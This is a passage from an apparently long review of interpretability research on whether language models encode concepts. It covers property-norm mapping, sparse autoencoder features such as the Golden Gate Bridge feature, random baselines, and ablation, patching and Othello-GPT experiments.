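These scores aren't directly comparable to 0.25, because F1 is calculated here for each property rather than each word. But they are much too high to come from guessing common properties. One weakness is that GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers checked only that it agreed with people about properties that people had listed. They don't report how often it wrongly added a property. Language models might score well partly because they share GPT-4o's mistakes, although an image encoder trained without any text also scored 47.0.

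### Random hypernyms

A hypernym names a broader category, as "bird" does for "raven". Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each noun's hypernyms with random ones but left its other properties unchanged. "Raven", for example, might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they took this as a sign that even corrupting essential knowledge makes no real difference.

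However, hypernyms are only a small part of the norms. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, put each pair of a McRae noun and its hypernym into five sentence patterns, such as "I like ravens and other animals". This produced 3,425 sentences from 685 pairs, or about 9% of the 7,259 entries. Figures from Devereux and colleagues suggest a similar share. They count 12.2 properties per noun without hypernyms for the 415 McRae nouns they compared, while the overall average with hypernyms is 13.4. If hypernyms were as predictable as other properties, a 9% loss would reduce the score from 0.25 to 0.23.

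There was some reason to expect a larger fall. *Feature2Vec* (2019) cites evidence that word vectors predict kinds better than attributes such as "is red" or "is round", and Oneata and colleagues also found kinds among the easiest properties to predict. If the map had predicted most of the hypernyms correctly, randomising them should have removed nearly one correct answer from every top ten, leaving the score well below 0.23. The map may have predicted few of them correctly, or common hypernyms such as "animal" may have stayed common after the change, so that the map could still predict them. Separate hypernym scores from before and after the change would help to decide between these explanations, but Herasimchyk and colleagues report only the score for all properties together.

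### Word length and the Binder norms

In one control, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced every Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the dimension's name. BERT's embeddings predicted the resulting order almost as well as the order of the real ratings, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.74. The paper's text gives the control score as 0.73, but its table lists 0.73 as the ceiling for this control.

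Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that the score is high because these numbers produce many ties. The lengths of the property names may also raise it. "Pain" has 4 letters, "bright" 6 and "temperature" 11, so they differ in length from "dog" by 1, 3 and 8 letters, and from "raven" by 1, 1 and 6. "Temperature" has the largest difference both times because it is a long word. A map could ignore the embedding, predict each property's average difference for every word and still get much of the order right.

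Real ratings may have the same problem, since most concrete things get higher ratings for some dimensions than for others. A high rank correlation could then reflect what words have in common instead of what distinguishes them. A baseline that predicts the average ratings for every word would test for this. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) uses one when it maps word vectors to ratings for eleven senses and kinds of action. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.74 depends on BERT.

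Herasimchyk and colleagues are therefore right that the raw scores don't show that an embedding encodes any particular property. A score of 0.25 is an average over 541 nouns and many properties, and a map could reach it without ever predicting "bird" for "raven". Evidence that an embedding encodes "bird" would have to come from predictions of that property for words outside the training data, with suitable controls. Herasimchyk and colleagues also say that the ceiling, not the embeddings, determines the scores, but their results don't establish this.

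### Similarity between words

Herasimchyk and colleagues think the mapping recovers how similar words are to one another, but not the properties that make them similar. They tested this with neighbourhood accuracy, which compares each word's nearest neighbours in the predicted table with its nearest neighbours in the real one. For example, if the two nouns closest to "raven" are "crow" and "blackbird" in the real table but "crow" and "bat" in the predicted one, one of the two neighbours is right, so the accuracy is 0.5. The researchers used each word's ten nearest neighbours.

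| Norms | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Binder | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The shuffled scores, which Abdelhalim and colleagues call "competitive", are what chance would produce if the neighbours came from the same group of test words. A tenth of the McRae nouns is about 54 words, so picking ten neighbours at random from the other 53 would score 10/53, or 0.19. For the Buchanan norms, the figure is 10/443, or 0.02. With real properties, the map got 3.7 of the ten McRae neighbours right, about twice what chance would give.

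Neighbourhood accuracy also has weaknesses. Herasimchyk and colleagues write that nonsensical scores no longer seem predictable under this measure. With the regression, differences in word length scored 0.25 on the McRae norms, compared with 0.37 for real properties. But with the small neural network, the paper's appendix reports 0.33 for word length and 0.36 for real properties. Word length is also a poor example of a nonsensical score, because the map could be recovering real information about it. BERT's tokenizer tends to split long words, and the average of several embeddings may well look different from a single one.

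Even perfect neighbours wouldn't reveal which properties the embeddings contain. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine between two rows of the table:

$$\cos(y, y') = \frac{y \cdot y'}{\lVert y \rVert \, \lVert y' \rVert}$$

If "raven" has the properties "bird", "black" and "has wings", and "penguin" has "bird", "black" and "swims", they share two of their three properties, so their cosine is 2/3. Swapping the labels "bird" and "fruit" throughout the table would label ravens and penguins as fruit and bananas as birds, but every cosine would stay the same.

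F1@10 does depend on the labels, and the map scored higher on it with real properties than with shuffled ones. But the map learned the labels from the norms, so it could predict "bird" for "raven" just because the embedding of "raven" resembles those of "crow" and "sparrow", whose lists include "bird". *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) uses a version of property inference that is designed to work this way. It spreads properties from known words to unknown ones according to the cosine between their embeddings.

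Comparing a trained map with a simple baseline can test whether it does more than copy ratings from similar words. *Words that make SENSE* includes such a baseline, which averages the ratings of a word's five nearest neighbours. Another test is to choose properties that some similar words don't share and some dissimilar words do. The title of a 2018 study gives the example that tigers and firearms are dangerous, but zebras and kitchen knives are not. Oneata and colleagues cite that study as evidence that embeddings reliably encode such properties, while *Feature2Vec* cites it for the finding that classifiers can't learn some properties at all. Both claims could be true of different properties.

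Many properties, though, are shared mostly by similar things. Most things that taste good are food, and most things that eat grass are animals, so a probe for either property may be detecting the broader category instead. Oneata and colleagues found that their probes did better on properties whose examples mostly fell into one category. The correlation was 0.54 for Gemma and 0.56 for GloVe. It was still 0.34 for the untrained image encoder, so part of the effect doesn't depend on anything a model has learned.

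Properties that sound different can also be correlated in word embeddings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used the embeddings of Gemma models to place words on 28 scales, such as bad to good and sick to healthy. A few dimensions captured most of the variation, and the first was mainly about good and bad, much as in human ratings of 301 words. A direction that predicts "healthy" may therefore mostly measure whether a word is positive. *Semantic projection* (2018) makes a more optimistic case for recovering distinct properties of objects from word embeddings, but a claim about any one property needs evidence that closely related properties can't explain the result.

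### Is similarity a kind of knowledge?

Herasimchyk and colleagues treat the shared similarities as a correlation with a common cause, not as knowledge of properties. But Devereux and colleagues write that knowing the meaning of "cat" or "sofa" is partly knowing how it forms categories with other concepts. On the connections account of understanding, a system that places ravens near crows and far from bananas has some of the structure that understanding requires. It acquired that structure from text and could use it to apply what it learns about crows to ravens.

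Similarity is still an imperfect guide to category membership. It is symmetrical, so "raven" is as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "raven", although all ravens are birds and most birds aren't ravens. It can also be higher for a non-member than for a member. In a set of vectors fitted to human judgements, "bee" has a similarity of 0.92 to "bird", while "penguin" has only 0.82. A system that relied on similarity alone would extend what it learned about birds to bees before extending it to penguins.

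In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) used these similarities to test whether language models behave like that. They asked four models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models could not have already learned whether robins are daxable. Between 79% and 85% of the time, the models favoured "Yes" for members of the category and "No" for everything else. On average, they favoured "Yes" for most members with low similarity, but for few similar things outside the category.

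The models also favoured "Yes" more strongly when the two categories were more similar, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.68. In experiments published in 1998, people were likewise more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sensitivity to similarity is therefore a poor reason to deny that a model knows about categories.

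Rodriguez and colleagues then searched the models' activations for the part that encodes whether one thing is a kind of another. They swapped that part between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as category membership predicted. It did in 80% to 85% of cases overall, but in only 63% to 67% of cases where similarity and category membership conflicted. They conclude that the models' internal states entangle similarity with category membership. The swaps worked best around layer 10 in one model and layers 10 to 20 in another, after the model had processed both nouns. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested embeddings from before any of this processing, so their results can't show whether a model distinguishes category membership from similarity in later layers.

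## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Probes and property inference can only find properties that researchers thought to label. A map trained on the McRae norms can predict only properties that people listed, such as that ravens are black. Researchers can also miss structure by using the wrong labels. The first linear probes of the Othello network were trained to detect black and white pieces, but the network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The color of the current player's pieces changes every turn, so a linear probe for black was unlikely to work.

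Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, cite the Othello case as a reason to use methods that don't need labels, such as sparse autoencoders. They also point out that every new probe needs its own dataset, whereas one run of a sparse autoencoder produces millions of candidate features. Their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024, is still the best-known case for the method.

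### Why not read single neurons?

A simpler way to avoid labels would be to look at the model's neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward networks, and work out what each one responds to. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly at right angles to one another. A model could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with little interference as long as only a few are in use at once. If so, each feature would be spread across many neurons, and researchers would need to find these directions rather than examine neurons one at a time.

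### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The encoder calculates a strength $f_i$ for each direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i) \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $c_i$ and $b$. If every direction has length 1, the quantity to minimise is

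$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how far the copy is from the original. The second penalizes the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activation is $(3, 0.2)$, the directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1. Using both directions reproduces the activation exactly, with a penalty of 3.2. Using only the first, at strength 3, gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 3, so the total falls to 3.04. Reducing the strength to 2.5 lowers the total to 2.79. The autoencoder therefore leaves out the small component and understates the large one. Templeton and colleagues think this second effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms the method.

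A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe activations accurately using only a few directions at a time. Researchers hope that people can also interpret these directions, but the training objective includes no measure of meaning.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. For 82% of the features in the smallest autoencoder, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, which suggests that most features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

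### Writing and scoring descriptions

A new feature is a direction identified only by a number. Researchers look at the passages where it is strongest to find out what it might correspond to. Doing this by hand for millions of features is too much work, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes a short description, such as "measurements and quantities".

A second step tests the description on passages that the first step didn't use. In one common version, a language model gets the description and passages with some words marked, and judges whether the marks show where the feature is active. In another, the model judges only whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. The description scores high if it lets the model make these judgments accurately.

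Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare what such methods show with what researchers often conclude from them. A good score for a feature's description means the description separates passages where the feature is active from passages where it isn't. It doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output or that the description names the right concept. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "raven" could get a perfect score with the description "the word raven", but that wouldn't show that the feature represents anything about birds.

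### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the 34 million features activated most strongly on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Three kinds of test can help assess whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good name for that feature.

A sensitivity test checks whether the feature is active whenever the text is about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. This feature had the highest average strength of any feature on every example. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had seen only activations from text. These results make it very unlikely that the feature just detects an English phrase. But Templeton and colleagues call this a basic check, because they had no unbiased way to collect texts about a topic and so couldn't measure sensitivity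 properly.

A specificity test checks whether the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge whenever the feature is active. Another feature, from the smallest autoencoder, is active for the bridge but also for the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. It would pass a sensitivity test for the bridge but not a specificity test, because it is a feature for tourist attractions. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand passages fitted the proposed description, on a scale from 0 to 3. The passages fitted very well where the bridge feature was strongly active. Where it was weakly active, they were often about other bridges or other sights in San Francisco.

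*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review, objects that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the input is unrelated to the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues note that the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most. Both points seem right. The name describes strong activations well, but if later layers also respond to weak ones, it describes only part of what the feature does.

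For the third test, Templeton and colleagues amplified the feature to ten times the highest value they had observed and let the model continue as usual. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This test shows how the feature affects the model's output, whereas sensitivity and specificity concern only what makes the feature active. The researchers had chosen the feature's name by looking at texts where it was active, then tested the name in conversations where the feature wasn't otherwise active, so the test could have shown that the name was wrong.

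*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* draws the stronger conclusion that the model uses the feature causally to produce its output and has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

### What extreme amplification leaves open

Amplifying the feature to ten times its maximum in the sample is weak evidence that the model uses it in normal operation. The later layers receive an input unlike those in training, and their output shows how they process that input. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature when someone asks how long the bridge is.

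Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for hatred and slurs. When they set the feature to twenty times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet produced racist rants, interrupted by condemnations of itself. They write that this doesn't mean the model would say such things when operating normally.

A more informative test would keep the feature within its usual range. Researchers could remove it and check whether the model's answers about the Golden Gate Bridge get worse while its answers about the Brooklyn Bridge stay the same.

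Their evidence for a feature related to addition comes closer to this. The feature is active on the name of a computer function that adds two numbers, but not on the same name when the function multiplies them. It is also active when the function calls another function that does the adding. When the researchers amplified the feature to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 for code that multiplies 1 by 2. This amplification was also extreme, but they separately estimated how much each feature contributed when the model worked through code with an addition function and no features were changed. The addition feature was among the top ten. They report no such estimate alongside the amplification of the bridge feature.

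### Good descriptions from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good description scores depend on anything a model has learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights. In a second version, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third, they used the models as they were before training. They then trained sparse autoencoders on all of these models and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

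The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "raven" never had the same embedding twice, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the random networks score well because their features track individual tokens. A random network still starts from the same embedding each time "raven" appears in its input, so its activations there have something in common. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active on that word, and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens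 at every depth, while in the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features in those layers respond to more abstract properties.

So an average description score is not enough to support premise 2, that the result is due to what the model has learned and isn't an artefact. Heap and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Their result also does little to weaken the case for the bridge feature, which doesn't depend on a description score alone. There is no reason to expect a random network to produce similar activations for the bridge's English name, its Chinese name and a photograph of it.

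### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth design found 43% and the other three found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong directions.

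On real models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, the paper compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had random decoder directions that never changed. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could change which inputs each feature responds to only by adjusting a threshold.

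| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising because its test involves intervention. The researchers replace some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French.

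However, these baselines are less random than they sound. The close matches come mostly from the autoencoder whose directions could move. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction it is learning to match. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions, the share of variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

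The description scores also depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it was fully trained in both versions with random decoder directions. When the researchers held the encoder fixed instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The editing test also involves training to select which feature strengths to swap. With 73,728 features to choose from, this training may find a combination that works even if no single feature stands for a country.

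Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general. Their narrower criticism is convincing. A high score on any of these measures means little until researchers know what a partly random autoencoder would score.

### Missing and composite features

If a model has a definite set of concepts and autoencoders find them, the features an autoencoder finds shouldn't depend much on how many it can have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small with autoencoders of different sizes.

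One study compared a sparse autoencoder with 768 features to one with 1,536. For each feature in the larger autoencoder, it looked for the most similar direction in the smaller one. For 657 features, or 43%, no direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information it had missed. A model may therefore represent something even if an autoencoder has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues think that even their largest autoencoder may have orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet.

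Larger autoencoders can merge features as well as find missing ones, because merging can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation for "blue square" is the sum of a direction for "blue" and one for "square", at right angles and each with strength 1. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the total strength, using both directions gives $2\lambda$. A single direction halfway between them can reproduce the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. A large autoencoder can therefore get a lower penalty with nine features, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, than with six features for the individual colours and shapes, even if the model itself treats colour and shape separately.

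To test whether features can be split into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that a large autoencoder had learned. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, where chance is 20%. The parts also resembled features that smaller autoencoders had found directly. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete.

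Whether "Einstein" counts as one feature or several therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size. Two autoencoders of the same size agreed much better, with 94% of features matched. However, Korznikov and colleagues cite other studies in which the features depended heavily on the random starting point. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports redundant features and features with more than one hidden meaning.

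### Do the features beat plain probes?

If sparse autoencoders separate a model's activations into meaningful parts, those parts should make it easier to detect properties of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, including tasks such as identifying front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they picked the features that differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe on how strongly those features activated. They compared these probes with several kinds of probe trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

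With plenty of data, the autoencoder method scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it to the available methods slightly lowered average performance. Adding it also brought no average improvement when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder features when it combined information from every token in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the features beat plain probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. When the plain probes also had a good way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

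The features also transferred badly. One, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. Its description was too broad, and unlike the bridge feature, it failed a basic test of sensitivity.

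This doesn't show that the features are unrelated to the model's concepts. The autoencoder discards some information in the activations, while a plain probe can use all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a list of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly.

Autoencoders were better at finding things that nobody had asked about. In a dataset of human-written and AI-written texts, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but was mostly active on punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, a flaw in the dataset that a probe could exploit. They later showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw, but they had found it with the autoencoder first, partly because its features came with descriptions.

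### Useful directions and the model's own concepts

There is evidence that researchers can use some of these directions to form hypotheses, find flaws in a dataset and change a model's output predictably. In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues also built simple probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find a feature, and these probe directions mostly failed to steer the model. But for detecting a known property when labels are available, a simple probe usually works at least as well as a feature.

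The claim that the directions are the model's own concepts is much harder to support. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training objective establishes only that the features are one sparse way to describe the activations. Other descriptions may do just as well, a problem known as identifiability, and results from Leask and colleagues suggest that they often do. The evidence for a single feature can still be good. Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction that is strongly active when the input concerns the bridge, across languages and in pictures, and amplifying it makes the model talk about the bridge. These findings are good evidence for premises 1 and 2 and some evidence for premise 3, but they don't extend to millions of other features that nobody has tested as carefully.

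Public descriptions have not always distinguished the two claims. When Anthropic publicly released a version of Claude with the amplified bridge feature in 2024, it announced that it had found "millions of concepts" in the model's "mind". Templeton and colleagues are more careful in the research paper, where they say that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features capture the model's computations. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, the most active features included one for AI becoming self-aware, but they warned that this doesn't imply the model is self-aware. Since 2025, some interpretability researchers have moved further from such claims. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge methods by progress on measurable tasks and do not try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals.

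## Whether the model uses what can be read from it

Premise 3 is that the model uses the information, meaning that it relies on the information to produce its behaviour. Philosophers such as Harding and Yetman count such use among the conditions for representation. To test for it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to its output. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the bridge feature, for example, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers changed. A probe's score doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because training and testing a probe doesn't change the language model.

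### Decodable but idle

Suppose a small model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The raven". Its activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, and the second is 1 for birds and −1 for everything else. To score "is", the output layer multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0. A probe can use the second number to correctly classify every noun as a bird or not, but changing that number has no effect on the choice between "is" and "are". The model might still use it to predict "wings" later in the sentence, so anyone who claims that a model uses some information has to specify the behaviour it is used for.

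Real networks also hold information that they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained older kinds of network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks learned from sentences in a mixture of tenses. Others learned only from pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. The researchers then trained probes to detect the tense of new sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.9% accurate after the mixed training and 82.8% accurate after the past-tense training, where chance is 50%.

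Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%. To rule out ready-made vectors as the source, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

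### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes something from the model. Researchers run the model on a text, set a component's output to zero or to its average value, and let the model finish its computation. They can also remove a single direction from an activation. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $x$ is the activation, the ablated activation is

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

If the model becomes worse at some task, it probably needed what the researchers removed.

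Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome".

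If it does, the component's state is enough to change the city in this context. Researchers can also patch only one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. With $x_A$ for the Eiffel Tower run and $x_B$ for the Colosseum run, the patched activation is

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Steering needs no second run. Researchers choose a direction and a strength $\alpha$, and add the direction to the activation:

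$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Steering tests whether pushing an activation in a chosen direction produces a particular behaviour. Researchers choose the strength of the push, and can set it high enough to produce values that the model would never produce by itself. Patching uses values from a real run, so it usually gives more evidence about the model's ordinary processing.

Ablation mainly tests whether a state is necessary for a behaviour, while patching and steering mainly test whether it is sufficient, given everything else the model is doing. A state can be one without being the other. If a model computes the same fact in two places, either may be sufficient for the behaviour, so ablating only one may have no effect. A state can also be necessary without determining what the model does, just as a radio needs its power cable to play the news, but plugging it in doesn't select the station.

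### Deleting grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then gave the remaining vector to the part of BERT that turns its last layer into a word. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

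| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word accuracy after deletion | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The probe for phrase starts scored well above the 59% it could get by always guessing the same answer, but deleting that property did not harm the model's performance. Deleting the twelve parts of speech harmed it a great deal. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the harm done by the deletion, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

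The last column is a control for general damage. Deleting the 45 parts of speech lowers accuracy from 94% to 12%, but deleting the same number of random directions already lowers it to 56.5%, so the whole fall can't be attributed to losing the parts of speech. Deletion can also remove other properties that correlate with the intended one. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by supplying the correct labels again and retraining the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the twelve parts of speech but only to 73.8% for labels of grammatical relations, so deleting the latter had also removed something else.

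The 94% for phrase starts comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to name. When the word was hidden, as it is in training, deleting phrase starts still reduced accuracy only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. But the researchers made these deletions only at the last layer, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them by that point. The method also leaves behind anything that a linear probe can't find. So the experiment shows that BERT's final step doesn't need linearly decodable phrase starts, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses them.

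### Othello-GPT

Researchers can better test whether a model uses information when the model plays a board game, because they can work out exactly how its output should change. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know its current colour.

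Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello games, not to win them. It trained only on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", with a separate token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. The network got no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are next to each other. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

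To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any of the games that open with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Some of the test boards may have come up in training, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only the moves, and these sequences were not in its training data.

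Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. The linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% they had on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh layer, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network.

The comparison with an untrained network is important because the moves determine the board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could recover the moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from them. An untrained network's activations also preserve information about the moves, so such a probe should have done well there too. Training had clearly made the board easier to read, but that didn't show that the network used it.

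### Changing the board

To test use, the researchers flipped one disc in the network's internal state and left the list of moves alone:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose a disc to flip.
2. At a middle layer, they adjusted the activation at the last position in small steps until the non-linear probe reported the other colour for that disc.
3. They let the network compute the next layer, then adjusted the activation again, and so on to the end. One adjustment wasn't enough, because later layers also receive information from activations that nobody has edited.
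4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

Suppose a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because the new disc would trap the two white discs between it and the black disc. If the edit turns the black disc white, Black can no longer trap them, so the network should stop predicting that move unless it is legal along another line.

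For a board with $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out as errors. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the edits didn't just switch the network to a game it had memorised.

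### Mine and yours

The successful edits depended on a non-linear probe, which left some doubt about how the network stored the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes the board more simply, by owner and not by colour. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when

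$$m \times t = 1$$

A linear probe can read $m$ if the network has a direction for $m$, but the probe can't multiply $m$ by $t$. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75%.

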